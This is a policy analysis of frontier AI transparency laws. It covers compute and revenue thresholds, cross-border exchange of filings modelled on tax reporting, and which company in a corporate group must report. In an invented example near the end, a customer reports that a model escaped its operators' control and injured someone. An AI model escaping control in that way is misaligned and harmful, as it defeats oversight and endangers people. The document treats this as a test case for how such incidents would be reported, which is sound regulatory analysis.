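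Of the 142 jurisdictions in the review, 41 had no exchange agreement and so were left out. About 20 of them must already have had a filing law, so they could collect reports from their own groups but could not receive any through exchange. Some small states may not want reports, but a government that passes a filing law is probably interested in what other governments collect.

A good review mostly shows that a jurisdiction has adequate laws and procedures. The reviews don't measure whether officials read the reports or collect more tax because of them. EY's *OECD releases outcomes of eighth peer review on BEPS Action 13* (2025) notes that 58 jurisdictions had at least one outstanding recommendation, and that the confidentiality assessments are not public because they describe governments' internal systems.

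The €750 million threshold provides better evidence on behaviour. A group with revenue of €760 million has to file, while an otherwise similar group with €740 million does not. Researchers can compare how groups just above and just below the threshold changed after the rule began. If those above it changed more, the rule is the likely cause.

Joshi (2020), in *Does Private Country-by-Country Reporting Deter Tax Avoidance and Income Shifting?*, made this comparison and found that reporting raised groups' effective tax rates by 1 to 2 percentage points. On profits of €75 million a year, that is an extra €750,000 to €1.5 million in tax. Joshi found only limited evidence that the groups had reduced the shifting of profit between countries that the reports were meant to expose.

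De Simone and Olbert (2022) used the same threshold in *Real Effects of Private Country-by-Country Disclosure* and found that groups that had to report increased investment and jobs in Europe, particularly in countries with favourable tax regimes. One plausible explanation is that they moved real activity to where they were already booking profits, so that the table would look less suspicious. If so, the companies responded to disclosure partly by making an arrangement that tax authorities disliked look better. An AI developer might likewise respond to a filing rule by improving whatever the form measures.

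These studies are good evidence that a confidential report can change what a company does, but weaker evidence that exchanging reports between governments does. Groups above the threshold had to file with their home authority and accept that it would share the report, and the comparison can't separate the two effects. The first reports covered 2016, and governments did not exchange any until June 2018, so any change before then was a response to the home filing or to the expectation of exchange. The results also come from groups with revenue close to €750 million, and may not hold for much larger ones.

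### Where the tax analogy holds

In one respect, exchange would be easier to administer for AI than for tax, because there are so few filers. Belfield expected international rules for frontier AI to concern only five to ten of the biggest companies. A home regulator could send each foreign partner a few files and discuss them by telephone.

The tax system also gets the division of documents about right. Detailed evidence goes directly to the authority that needs it, and only a short, standard summary circulates widely. A similar summary for AI might contain the model's name and identifier, its training compute, the dangerous capabilities that the developer tested for, whether any result crossed a threshold, and whether the developer has reported an incident. The instructions for a weapons test would stay with the home regulator. The identifier could be the shared one that Buckley and colleagues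 propose, which would let a regulator in Brazil be sure that it and the AI Office were discussing the same model.

Correcting errors through the home authority would work for AI too. If a Japanese official noticed that a developer's filing left out a test mentioned in its public model report, the official could tell the AI Office, which can demand an explanation under threat of a fine. Japan would benefit from the EU's powers without passing a similar law.

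### Where it breaks down

Every state has a claim to tax the profits made on its territory, so it is fairly easy to decide that a tax report should go to the countries where the group has a company or a taxable branch. The same rule would send an AI filing to the countries where the developer has offices. But a model is available over the internet in many countries where its developer employs nobody, and a cyberattack carried out with it could hit a water utility in a country where it isn't on sale. A rule based on possible harm would include nearly every state, which is far too many to receive a file containing dangerous information. A narrower rule would need a test of whether a state has enough at stake to receive the file, and no government has yet had to apply one.

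The contents are also less uniform. Two tax authorities will mean much the same thing by €400 million, even if they disagree about why a company made that much in a small territory. The meaning of a statement that a model gave novices "limited help" with a biological procedure depends on who the novices were, which version of the model they used and what the testers counted as success. A regulator could receive the summary without the details needed to interpret it. Common tests would reduce this problem, but Scholefield and colleagues report that researchers generally consider evaluation an immature science.

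The tax timetable is also slow. A report on 2027 reaches foreign authorities by the end of March 2029. That delay is tolerable for an audit, since the profits and the company will still be there. But a frontier model released in January 2027 may have several successors by then, and an incident involving it would be long past. AI regulators would need to exchange reports within days for incidents and within weeks for new models, which would leave them less time to check a filing before sending it.

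Confidential tax reports can embarrass a company or help its competitors if they leak. A full AI filing is more dangerous to hold, and each additional recipient adds to the danger. Suppose, for illustration, that every office holding a file had an independent 1 percent chance of a serious breach each year. The chance of at least one breach in a year would be about 5 percent with five offices and about 33 percent with 40. Sharing anything more than a summary across a network the size of Greece's would therefore be reckless.

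Misuse of AI filings would also be harder to detect. When a tax authority improperly bases a bill on a country-by-country report, the company receives the bill and can protest. If a government passed an AI filing to its own intelligence service or to a favoured national developer, the company that wrote it might never find out. The sending government could suspend exchange only after discovering the breach, and by then the recipient would have read everything it had been sent.

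Reciprocity may be the hardest part to reproduce. Large multinational groups have parent companies in many countries, so most governments in the tax system both send and receive filings. The developers covered by the American and European laws are overwhelmingly American. If parent companies filed in their home countries, the United States would send out most of the valuable filings and get few in return, and it has no federal law that requires developers to file them. The US government would want something else in exchange, such as access to markets or a similar commitment from China. The proposals by Trager and Belfield, which tie participation to trade and chips, therefore account for governments' motives more realistically than a simple copy of the tax rules would.

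Finally, most of the treaties that authorise the exchange of tax information were already in place before Action 13 introduced the country-by-country report, and governments had recently set up a similar automatic exchange for bank account information. AI regulators have no comparable network of treaties, so they would have to negotiate the power to share filings as well as the details of what to share.

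## Which developers should be covered

Before regulators can exchange filings, a law has to define who must file. The tax rules use a single revenue threshold of €750 million. An AI law can't rely on revenue alone, because a company's income is a poor indicator of whether it has built a dangerous model. The laws and bills on frontier AI therefore start with training compute. Some also use revenue, or spending on AI development, to decide how much each developer has to do.

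### The thresholds in three laws

| Law or bill | Test | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | About 10^23 FLOP, for a model that generates language, or images or video from text | Summary of training content, documents for business customers, technical documentation |
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 FLOP | The above, plus risk assessment, security measures and incident reports |
| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 FLOP | Basic model report, incident reports |
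| California SB 53, "large" | The above, plus revenue over $500 million in the previous calendar year | Safety framework, risk summaries in model reports, summaries of risk from internal use |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 text | More than 10^26 FLOP | Model report, incident reports |
| FRONTIER Act, "large" | The above, plus revenue over $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending, both over 36 months | Safety framework, yearly compliance audit, registration |
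| FRONTIER Act, "very large" | The above, but with revenue over $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending, both over 36 months | Assessment by a licensed verifier |

In the EU, the Commission treats 10^23 FLOP as a sign that a model is general-purpose, and the Act presumes that a model above 10^25 FLOP carries systemic risk unless the provider shows otherwise. The American figures, by contrast, are fixed thresholds. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that Utah's HB 286, which failed in the state Senate, used the same two figures as the three state laws.

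The FRONTIER Act's tiers are cumulative, so a very large developer also has every duty of the two tiers below. The Act's revenue figures cover three years, so they can't be compared directly with California's. Its $50 million over 36 months is less than $17 million a year. The June draft that preceded the bill had a single $500 million revenue test, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Representative Scott Franklin, a Republican cosponsor, defended the July version by arguing that not every AI developer should face the same regulation, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

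It is unclear whether Trahan's November revision keeps these tiers, so the July figures may be out of date. The revision's full text was still not public on 29 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Neither that article nor the comparison by Hashim and colleagues mentions the tiers.

### What each trigger measures and misses

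Training compute is a rough measure of what a model can do, since models trained with more compute tend to score better on tests. A developer also knows roughly how much compute it will use before training starts, so a compute threshold, unlike a capability test, lets a law impose duties before the model is finished.

A compute threshold is in effect also a spending threshold. *Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, 2024) estimated that a 10^23-FLOP training run cost hundreds of thousands of dollars or more. At those prices, a run a thousand times larger (10^26 FLOP) would cost hundreds of millions. Chips have improved since then, so companies with less money can now reach the same threshold.

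Judging models by their training compute can overstate or understate how dangerous they are. Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute that tracks AI development, lists the video generators Sora, Veo 2 and Veo 3 among the models that probably exceed 10^25 FLOP, though a video generator is unlikely to help someone make a biological weapon. The institute also looked for biology models above that level and found none. A specialised biology model could be dangerous at a small fraction of that compute. Even above the threshold, these laws probably wouldn't cover it because it isn't general-purpose.

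Revenue is much easier to check, since accountants already audit it, and it shows which companies can afford a compliance department. But it leaves out money from investors, which funds most young laboratories. California's test is also slow to take effect, because the definition, which Counsel Stack reproduces, uses revenue from the preceding calendar year. A developer that earns $200 million in 2026 and $3 billion in 2027 becomes a large developer only in January 2028. The FRONTIER Act's test would cover the previous 36 months and apply afresh on the first day of every month.

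Spending is the closest measure of the scale of a company's AI work. It includes failed experiments, which don't show up in the compute total of any finished model. The July text from the U.S. House of Representatives counts money attributable to AI development, training, fine-tuning, modification, security or evaluation, however the company treats it in its accounts.

No standard line in a company's accounts matches that definition. If a $3 billion data centre trains models for part of the day and answers customers' questions for the rest, someone has to decide how much of its cost counts as development, and a company near a threshold has a reason to choose a low share. The definition also slightly discourages spending on security and evaluation, because it includes both. A developer that has spent $990 million could enter the large tier by spending another $10 million on safety tests. This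 would rarely change a decision at a company that spends billions, but Congress could easily exclude both categories.

### Four invented developers

To illustrate the differences, suppose four developers offer their models in Europe and the United States. The figures for their AI spending cover the past 36 months.

| Developer | Training compute | Revenue | AI spending | EU AI Act | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act, July text |
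|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research lab | 2 × 10^26 | None | $2 billion | Systemic-risk duties | Lowest tier | Lowest tier |
| Growing company | 3 × 10^26 | $300 million a year | $4 billion | Systemic-risk duties | Lowest tier | Large |
| AI unit of a retail group | 1.2 × 10^26 | Group: $60 billion a year | $600 million | Systemic-risk duties | Large | Lowest tier |
| Efficient developer | 5 × 10^25 | $2 billion a year | $6 billion | Systemic-risk duties | None | None |

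Investors fund the research lab, which offers its model as a free preview and has no revenue. It has spent twice what the FRONTIER Act's large tier requires, but under the July text a large developer must meet both the spending and revenue conditions. The lab would stay in the lowest tier even if its spending rose to $20 billion. It would have to publish a model report and report incidents, but it would not need a safety framework, audit or verifier. The bill would still require slightly more of the lab than California does, because even the lowest tier's model reports must cover risk assessments, according to the summary by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan.

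This looks like a design mistake. A revenue floor makes sense if it protects small organisations from costs they can't bear, but an organisation that can spend $1 billion on AI can afford an auditor. Changing "both" to "either" would go too far, because any frontier developer with more than $50 million of revenue over three years would then count as large. It would be better to drop the revenue condition from the large tier and keep the spending one.

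The EU would treat the research lab as strictly as the other three, since its compute thresholds do not depend on revenue. But the EU duties would probably not apply if the lab kept its model in-house, because they concern models placed on the European market. A secretive lab with no product is therefore the hardest developer for all three laws to cover.

The growing company falls below California's $500 million threshold, so it doesn't need a safety framework there. The FRONTIER Act would require it to write one, because its revenue over 36 months is $900 million, well above the Act's $50 million threshold, and it has spent four times the Act's spending threshold.

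The result is reversed for the retail group's AI unit. California includes affiliates' revenue, so a small team inside a huge group counts as a large developer. The FRONTIER Act also combines the group's figures, but the group has spent only $600 million on AI. If a sister company had spent another $400 million on its own AI models, the total would reach $1 billion and the unit would move up a tier.

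The efficient developer is richer than the first two and has spent more on AI than any of the others. Neither American test covers it, because revenue and spending matter only after a company has started to train a model above 10^26 FLOP. Its model is at five times the European threshold. If that model is as capable as the research lab's, the American compute threshold is too high for this developer.

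### How many models and companies are above each line

Public counts of AI models are least complete where completeness matters most. The figures below come from Rahman and colleagues, several Epoch AI datasets, and two forecasts made in spring 2025. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) covers the period to the end of 2028, and *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (Epoch AI, 2025) covers the years to 2030.

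| Threshold | Models counted so far | Forecast total |
|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP | 81 in April 2024; at least 324 in May 2025 | None in these studies |
| 10^25 FLOP | 33 by mid-2025, with 22 more that Epoch could not rule out | 103 to 306 by the end of 2028 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 3 with public estimates: Grok 3, Grok 4 and, less certainly, Claude Opus 4 | About 30 by the start of 2027 (10 to 80); 235 by 2030 (61 to 528) |

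The 33 models above 10^25 FLOP came from 12 developers. OpenAI made eight of them, Google six and Anthropic five. Seven of the 12 developers are American and three are Chinese; the other two are Mistral of France and the Saudi oil company Aramco.

The forecasts concern models, but a regulator also needs to know how many companies will file. If developers continued to average nearly three models each, 30 models would mean about 11 companies and 235 would mean about 85. The number in 2030 will probably be lower, because the leading companies will keep adding models and raise that average. Supervising even half of 85 companies would still be a different job from supervising the handful that legislators have in mind.

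The paperwork would grow faster than either count, because Epoch counts a base model and the versions built on it as one model, while American rules require a new model report for each substantially modified version. For example, Epoch counts DeepSeek-V3 and the reasoning model built on it, DeepSeek-R1, only once.

The middle forecast for 10^26 may be too high. It assumes that the number of notable new models grows by 18 percent a year, but Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that fewer appeared in 2025 than in 2024, with the frontier concentrated in fewer organisations. This points towards the lower end of the range, though one year is weak evidence and some models enter these datasets late.

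Developers are also disclosing less. According to the Stanford report, the most capable systems are the least transparent. Epoch AI's key findings still list Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, as the largest known training run. Epoch AI also estimates that training compute for frontier language models grows about fivefold a year. On that trend, a frontier run a year after Grok 4 would have used about 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP. Either growth has slowed or, more likely, companies have trained larger models without publishing the figures. The three models in the last row are therefore a minimum, and probably a poor guide to how many companies California already covers.

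When a company publishes nothing, Epoch sometimes estimates compute from test scores. When it checked this method on models whose compute was known, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The estimate for DeepSeek-V2 was more than four times too high. Epoch puts Claude Opus 4 between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26 FLOP, so it could fall on either side of the American threshold. Anthropic's status doesn't depend on that one model, but a less well-known company's status might depend on a single model.

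A regulator without inside information has the same difficulty. The EU deals with it by requiring providers to notify the Commission. New York's disclosure statement and the FRONTIER Act's registry apply only to large developers, so a smaller one that undercounted its compute would file nothing, and the authority might have no reason to ask.

### Efficiency and distillation

The compute needed for a dangerous capability falls as researchers find ways to get more from each operation, so a fixed compute threshold can miss dangerous models. Suppose a certain skill in cyberattacks takes 2 × 10^26 FLOP in 2026 and the requirement halves every year. By 2028 a developer could produce the same skill with 5 × 10^25 FLOP and would not have to report to any American regulator.

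Distillation makes it easier to build a capable model that stays below the size threshold. A developer uses a strong model to solve many problems, then trains a smaller model on the answers. The smaller model learns much of the skill without repeating the work that produced it, so it may fall far below the threshold even though the original model was far above it.

There is good evidence that followers catch up quickly. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* page reported in October 2026 that open-weight models were six to seven months behind closed ones in cyber capabilities. The best of them was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. This finding concerns capability and doesn't show that the followers stayed below 10^26 FLOP. Some of the catching up has come from using more compute. In April 2024, the largest downloadable model known to Rahman and colleagues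 had taken 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, released later that year, took ten times as much.

Supporters of a high threshold can still argue that it covers the right companies. If a new danger appears first in the largest models, reports on those models give governments about six months' notice before anyone can download a similar one. Hospitals and banks could use that time to repair their software. The reports are less useful for judging the smaller developers that follow, since a report on OpenAI's safeguards doesn't show whether another developer has any. The case for a high threshold is therefore stronger for reports meant to warn governments than for rules meant to make each developer manage its own risks.

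### Compute outside the main training run

The American rule counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards the total. How it applies is clear when one company does all the work, but much less clear when the work passes from one company to another.

Suppose one developer uses 9 × 10^25 FLOP to train a model and publishes the weights, and a second company then uses 2 × 10^25 FLOP to improve it. The finished model took a total of 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP, so it is a frontier model under SB 53. But the statute defines a frontier developer as a person who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to pass the threshold, and neither company has done so alone. On a natural reading, no frontier developer would be responsible for the model. A court might instead attribute the whole total to the second company, because the definition of a frontier model includes the original run. The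 legislature could settle the question with a one-sentence amendment.

Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model generally becomes the provider of the new version if it uses more than a third of the original compute. The second company in the example used 22 percent, so it would not become the provider. The first would still have duties in Europe, since its model is well above 10^25 FLOP.

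Synthetic data raises a similar problem. When a developer uses one model to write training material for another, generating that material can take a lot of compute. A recital to the EU's AI Act says this compute counts towards the total. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act don't mention generating data, so a developer could reasonably leave it out. A developer that bought the outputs of another company's model might not know how much compute they took to generate.

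None of the three laws counts the compute a model uses while it answers. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before replying, and they often do better with more time. Epoch could not use test scores to estimate training compute for OpenAI's o1 and o3 or Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, because this extra work breaks the usual link between scores and training compute. A model below the threshold might therefore perform like one above it when a customer pays for more thinking. No threshold based on training compute can account for this, because the customer decides how much to pay after training is over.

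### Who may move the line

The growing number of large models is a reason to raise the threshold, while efficiency gains and distillation are reasons to lower it. Whoever can change it will have to weigh these reasons against each other, and the laws differ widely on who that is.

The EU gives its officials the most freedom. The Commission can amend the 10^25 threshold as technology changes, and it can designate a single model below it based on the model's capabilities, training data or number of users. Designation works well against distillation, but only once officials have learned about the model. It lets the Commission cover one unusually strong small model without imposing duties on every developer that used the same compute.

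California's Department of Technology can only recommend changes. The legislature then has to pass them, which takes longer but lets elected members decide whom the law covers.

Under the FRONTIER Act's July text, the new Under Secretary of Commerce could raise the thresholds for compute, revenue and spending but not lower them. The Under Secretary would review the thresholds at least every two years, and any change would take effect no sooner than 180 days after publication. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a commentary on the bill, objects to this one-way power.

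The objection is sound, and the bill's own criteria support it. The Under Secretary would have to set each threshold to cover the developers whose activities present catastrophic risk, taking account of advances in algorithms and hardware. Those advances mostly reduce the compute needed to produce the same danger. If the Under Secretary concluded that models at 3 × 10^25 FLOP had become dangerous, meeting the criteria would require lowering the threshold, which the bill would forbid.

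One argument for the restriction is that small developers plan training runs and raise money months ahead, so they want to know that an official can't suddenly bring them under the Act. Congress could give them most of that security by letting officials lower the threshold, but with a longer notice period. Or it could copy the EU's power to designate individual models, with a right of appeal.

Reviewing the threshold every two years may also be too slow when it needs to rise. If the largest training runs grow fivefold a year, they will be 25 times bigger by the next review. A threshold that covers only the leading developers at the start could then cover many companies well behind them.

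One alternative is a threshold that rises automatically as training compute grows. Epoch AI defines a frontier model as one that ranked in the top five by training compute when it was released. A law could similarly cover any model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest run so far. In Epoch's middle forecast, about 11 notable models released in 2030 would meet that threshold, while the total number of models above 10^26 FLOP would have reached 235.

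Such a rule would keep the number of filings manageable, but a developer could not be sure whether it was covered without knowing how much compute its rivals had used, which companies increasingly keep secret. The rule would also drop models from the list once others overtook them, even though a model that can help a novice make a biological weapon is no safer after someone trains a bigger one.

A moving threshold would therefore suit the most expensive duties, such as verification twice a year, better than basic ones. Incident reports and a short model report cost little, and a regulator has good reason to want them from efficient developers as well as the largest ones. Applying these basic duties at 10^25 FLOP, as Europe already does for incident reports, would cover efficient developers without requiring them to hire a verifier.

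## Which company in a group must answer

Once a law covers a developer, a company has to sign the filing, but in a corporate group that company may know only part of what the regulator needs. One subsidiary can train the model while the parent owns the weights, another subsidiary sells access and a fourth company runs the data centre, each in a different country. If the law places the duty on the company that trained the model, it covers the people who ran the safety tests but may miss those who guard the weights or answer customers' complaints. That company may also have very little money.

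Lawmakers can take account of a developer's corporate group in three separate decisions: how to measure the developer's size, who must file, and how regulators can get information from sister companies. The American laws measure size across the whole group, but they require only the developer to file and contain almost nothing on information held by its sister companies.

### Group size, but a single filer

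In California, New York and Illinois, a parent's revenue can make a small subsidiary count as a large developer, yet the parent doesn't have to write a safety framework or report an incident. The July 2026 text of the FRONTIER Act, published by the U.S. House of Representatives, also adds up affiliates' revenue and AI spending but places the disclosure duties on the developer. A sales subsidiary usually has no duties either. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reads the New York law as excluding companies that only use, deploy, license or host models that others developed.

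Neither the three state laws nor the EU AI Act requires a company to file merely because it is a parent company. New York's law comes closest, apparently by accident. Its rule on ownership statements, reproduced in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*, provides that if "such owner or the ultimate parent" is publicly traded, "such owner shall file" a list of major holders. The section does not identify the owner. It probably means the developer, and the FRONTIER Act's version of the clause refers to the developer instead. A state would have a weak case if it relied on this phrase to demand a filing from a parent.

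Adding up revenue across a group can also decide whether a penalty applies. In New York and Illinois, the main penalty clause covers only large frontier developers. A laboratory with $40 million of revenue must report critical safety incidents, but that clause sets no penalty for failing to report them. If counting its parent's revenue makes the laboratory a large frontier developer, the same failure can bring a $1 million penalty.

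The state definitions use "gross revenues" and don't explain how to treat payments inside a group. Suppose a sales company collects $300 million from customers and pays its sister laboratory $250 million for the model. The two companies' revenues add up to $550 million, which is above the threshold, even though customers paid only $300 million. Accountants cancel internal payments when they prepare group accounts, and the laws should probably exclude them too.

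### Who counts as an affiliate

The three states all define an affiliate as a person "controlling, controlled by, or under common control with" another, "directly or indirectly, through one or more intermediaries". The July FRONTIER text omits "directly". It describes an entity that "controls another entity through an intermediary", or that is under the other's control, or under common control with it, "through such intermediary".

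Read literally, the bill therefore omits direct control, with some strange results:

| Relationship to the developer | State laws | FRONTIER Act, July text, read literally |
|---|---|---|
| Parent that holds the developer's shares itself | Affiliate | Not an affiliate |
| Parent that holds them through a holding company | Affiliate | Affiliate |
| The holding company in between | Affiliate | Not an affiliate |
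| Sister company, where one parent holds both directly | Affiliate | Unclear, because the parent may or may not be an "intermediary" |

A conglomerate could leave a coverage tier by removing a holding company from its chain of ownership, which can't be what the sponsors wanted. A court might well refuse to read the clause that way. But the bill allows penalties of up to $1 million for each day of a violation, so a company would have good reason to try the argument. Adding "directly or" to the clause would solve the problem.

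New York and Illinois also define "person". The New York State Legislature's *Definitions* (2026) lists individuals, so an AI laboratory and a car company that the same founder controls are affiliates even if neither owns a share in the other. It also lists a "group of persons acting in concert", so an attorney general might argue that a parent and subsidiary that planned and paid for a training run together are one person, and that this person trained the model. That is probably the most direct way to hold a parent liable under existing law, though no court has tested it. California's definitions, as Counsel Stack reproduces them, leave "person" undefined.

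### Investors and the missing definition of control

None of these definitions explains what "control" means. A company that owns 80 percent of a laboratory's voting shares clearly controls it. It is much harder to say whether a cloud company does if it has 30 percent of the shares, one board seat and a contract to supply all the laboratory's computing.

Other areas of American law use different tests. Securities regulations define control as the power to direct a company's management and policies, whether through votes, a contract or some other means. Under that test, the cloud company's control might depend on whether its contract let it veto a training run. Under the Bank Holding Company Act, owning 25 percent of a class of voting shares is enough, so the cloud company would have control regardless of its contract.

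The choice matters most for young laboratories. A laboratory with $60 million in revenue would avoid the heavier state duties on its own revenue, but would become a large developer if the cloud company's revenue counted. The choice makes no difference to the biggest laboratories, whose own revenue already exceeds the threshold. A passive minority stake seems a poor reason to require a safety framework, although the investor's money may have paid for the model. A legislature that wants to count that money would do better to use a spending test than to broaden the definition of control.

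The ownership statements required in New York and Illinois won't settle many of these cases, because they identify the developer's owners. A trust that appoints most of the directors but has no financial stake might not appear in them. If the developer is publicly traded, a founder with 12 percent of the shares and 55 percent of the votes would appear only if "interest" can mean votes.

The statements also don't have to list sister companies, though the sisters' revenue helps decide whether the developer must file one. A transfer of the model's ownership requires a new statement, but the statement doesn't have to name the model's owner. The Illinois text requires developers to renew the statement every year, while New York requires it every two years. The FRONTIER Act would also require annual renewal, and its penalty for operating without a statement would be $10,000 a day, ten times the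 states' penalty. None of the three texts requires the public list of filers to name the filers' owners.

### Information in the rest of the group

A developer must publish a model report when it deploys a model, which the state laws define as making it available to a "third party". The laws don't specify whether a sister company is a third party. If it is, handing the model to the group's sales company counts as deployment, and the laboratory must publish a report before any customer has access. If it isn't, the laboratory hasn't deployed the model, and the sales company can make it available to the public with no duty to publish anything, because it isn't a frontier developer. A court would probably avoid this result by treating the sales company as the laboratory's agent, but a clearer definition would be safer.

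Auditors may face the same boundary between companies. The Illinois Act entitles an auditor to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the job but doesn't specify which company must provide them. A subsidiary can open its own records but can only ask its parent to open the parent's. The FRONTIER Act would partly address this by requiring its licensed verifiers to describe in the assessment any material limit on their access, so the Under Secretary would at least learn if a sister company had refused to help.

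The Illinois rule on auditors' independence has a similar gap. It bars the developer and the auditor from holding a financial interest in each other, but doesn't mention the developer's parent. Read narrowly, it would let a parent own a fifth of the firm that audits its subsidiary.

A group's structure can also weaken protection for employees. Illinois bars a frontier developer from retaliating against safety staff who report a danger or a violation. If the parent company employs the safety team, this clause does not restrain the company with the most power to dismiss them. The state's general whistleblower law may still protect them.

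### The European provider and its representative

The EU AI Act places its duties on the "provider" of a model. A provider is a person or organisation that develops a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name or trademark. A parent company that pays a subsidiary to train a model and then sells the model under its own brand can therefore be the provider. Its duties come from marketing the model, so it would have them even if an unrelated company had done the training.

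This definition fits corporate groups better than the American one, since the company whose name is on the product usually has money and influence over the others. But a group can use its contracts and branding to influence which company is responsible. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, the coordinator of a collaboration between several organisations will usually be the provider, but the guidelines don't appear to set a rule for corporate groups.

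A provider based outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative in the EU before placing a model on the market there, unless the model is open-source and poses no systemic risk. The representative checks that the provider has prepared the technical documentation, keeps a copy for ten years and gives it to the AI Office on request. If the representative believes the provider is breaking the Act, it must end the arrangement and tell the AI Office why. The AI Office therefore has a contact in the EU, though the representative has only the information the provider gives it.

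The provider's worldwide turnover determines the maximum fine, but the Act does not settle whether the rest of the group's turnover counts. If a provider has a turnover of €300 million and its group has €20 billion, the cap is €15 million based on the provider's turnover alone and €600 million based on the whole group's. In competition cases the Commission treats a parent and the subsidiaries it controls as one undertaking. It may want to do the same here, but the clause on general-purpose models refers to "providers".

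### The case for regulating the company

Some of these difficulties come from starting with a model and then looking for the company behind it. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose starting with the company. Their sample clause covers any individual or entity that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The duties would then apply to all the company's risky activities.

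Their best argument is that some dangers don't come from any single model. A developer may fail to protect an algorithm that would let a foreign government build its own powerful models, or may hire someone who sabotages its safety systems. Two models can also be more dangerous together. For example, one might be a highly capable autonomous agent without sensitive biological knowledge, and the other a much weaker model that has it. An accurate report on either model could miss the combined risk.

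Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers with banks. American law often regulates banks as institutions because a failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe product risky overnight. By contrast, what a drug's maker does after the drug leaves the factory doesn't usually make it more dangerous. A widely used AI system is more like a bank's product, since its safety depends on continuous monitoring.

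Their approach would remove the argument over which models count as "new" or "substantially modified" for disclosure. A company would report at regular intervals on any major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies it had found in any model it was training, storing or using. It would also report between those dates if it made a major decision that could sharply increase capability or risk. A developer that improved its model through a hundred small updates could not avoid reporting by calling each one minor.

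One objection is that a company could evade the rules by dividing its spending among several subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already deal with this kind of evasion. Courts sometimes hold owners liable for a company's debts, labour law can treat connected businesses as one employer, and banking law uses common-control tests. They add that evasion would be easy to notice among so few companies. That is plausible for a crude scheme, but litigation is slow, and many groups divide research between subsidiaries for ordinary tax or hiring reasons. SB 53 is better drafted on this point than their sample clause, which doesn't add up affiliates' spending even though the paper elsewhere mentions "closely related groups of entities".

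Dangerous capabilities may also spread to companies that spend far less than $1 billion. Caputo (2025) warned that if progress stopped depending on enormous training runs, regulators could no longer concentrate on a few large companies. Stanford HAI found that frontier development is concentrated, which suggests that this hasn't happened among the leading companies, though it could still happen among those behind them. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that they have no very good answer for systems behind the frontier, but argue that the leading companies would still pose distinctive risks and need rules of their own.

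The Center for Data Innovation prefers a definition based on dangerous capabilities. CAISI would develop this definition with industry and update it, and it would cover a small company with an unusually dangerous model. Ball and Ramakrishnan object that if the law applied only once a developer found a dangerous capability, the developer would have a reason not to look. This objection seems decisive against using capability as the only trigger.

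Existing laws already mix rules about models with rules about companies. SB 53 uses a model's training compute to decide whether a developer is covered, but some of the duties, such as describing internal governance, concern the company. Ball and Ramakrishnan call this kind of design a sensible intermediate step. Morrison Foerster explains that New York moved further in this direction in 2026, when it replaced a compute-based definition of a large developer with one based on revenue. A self-regulatory organisation whose rules bind every frontier developer, of the kind Lawfare describes, would go further still. Its founders would also have to decide whether the member is the laboratory or the group.

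### One group in three countries

In an invented example, a group's parent is a listed Japanese electronics company with revenue of $30 billion a year. The parent owns the weights of the group's AI model and the data centre, and spends $1.2 billion a year on computing for AI training. Its Canadian laboratory, which it owns directly, trained the model with 2 × 10^26 operations. The laboratory receives $320 million a year from the parent and spends $300 million of it on AI development. An Irish subsidiary sells access to the model in Europe and the United States under the parent's brand.

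| Rules | Who files | Whose size counts |
|---|---|---|
| California, New York and Illinois | The Canadian laboratory, as a large developer | The whole group |
| FRONTIER Act, July text, read literally | The Canadian laboratory, in the lowest tier | The laboratory, perhaps with the Irish company |
| The same text with direct control added | The Canadian laboratory, as a large developer | The whole group |
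| EU AI Act | Probably the Japanese parent, as provider | The parent, with the group's share unsettled |

Reading FRONTIER literally makes a large difference to the laboratory's duties. Over 36 months the laboratory has spent $900 million, just under the $1 billion threshold, while its parent has spent $3.6 billion on computing. If the parent's spending is not counted, the laboratory needs no safety framework or audit.

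Under the state laws, the laboratory has to publish a framework that describes how it protects the weights, but the parent controls the servers where they are stored. If the parent's engineers relax the access rules, the laboratory may break its own framework without knowing. The parent may also use the model to write software for its factories, and the laboratory could argue that it doesn't have to summarise this for the state because it isn't "internal use".

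Suppose that a customer in New York tells the Irish company on a Friday that the model escaped its operators' control and injured someone. The support team passes this to Canada the following Thursday. New York's 72-hour deadline runs from when the frontier developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. On a strict reading, the report is due on Sunday, nine days after the customer's call. The state could argue that the Irish company's knowledge counts as the laboratory's, but the Act doesn't provide for that.

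Any penalty would also fall on the Canadian laboratory and could be hard to collect, because Canadian courts, like those of most common-law countries, generally won't enforce another state's penalties, and the American customers' money goes to Ireland. The New York State Senate's text also allows a daily penalty against "any person" that operates a large frontier model in New York without a current ownership statement, which might apply to the Irish company. That would help if the laboratory failed to file the statement, but not if it filed one and then missed an incident.

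The parent would probably file in Europe, because it had the model developed and sells it under its own brand. It could appoint the Irish company as its representative. The AI Office could then demand the Canadian test records from the parent, which can make the laboratory hand them over.

### What a parent-filing rule would change

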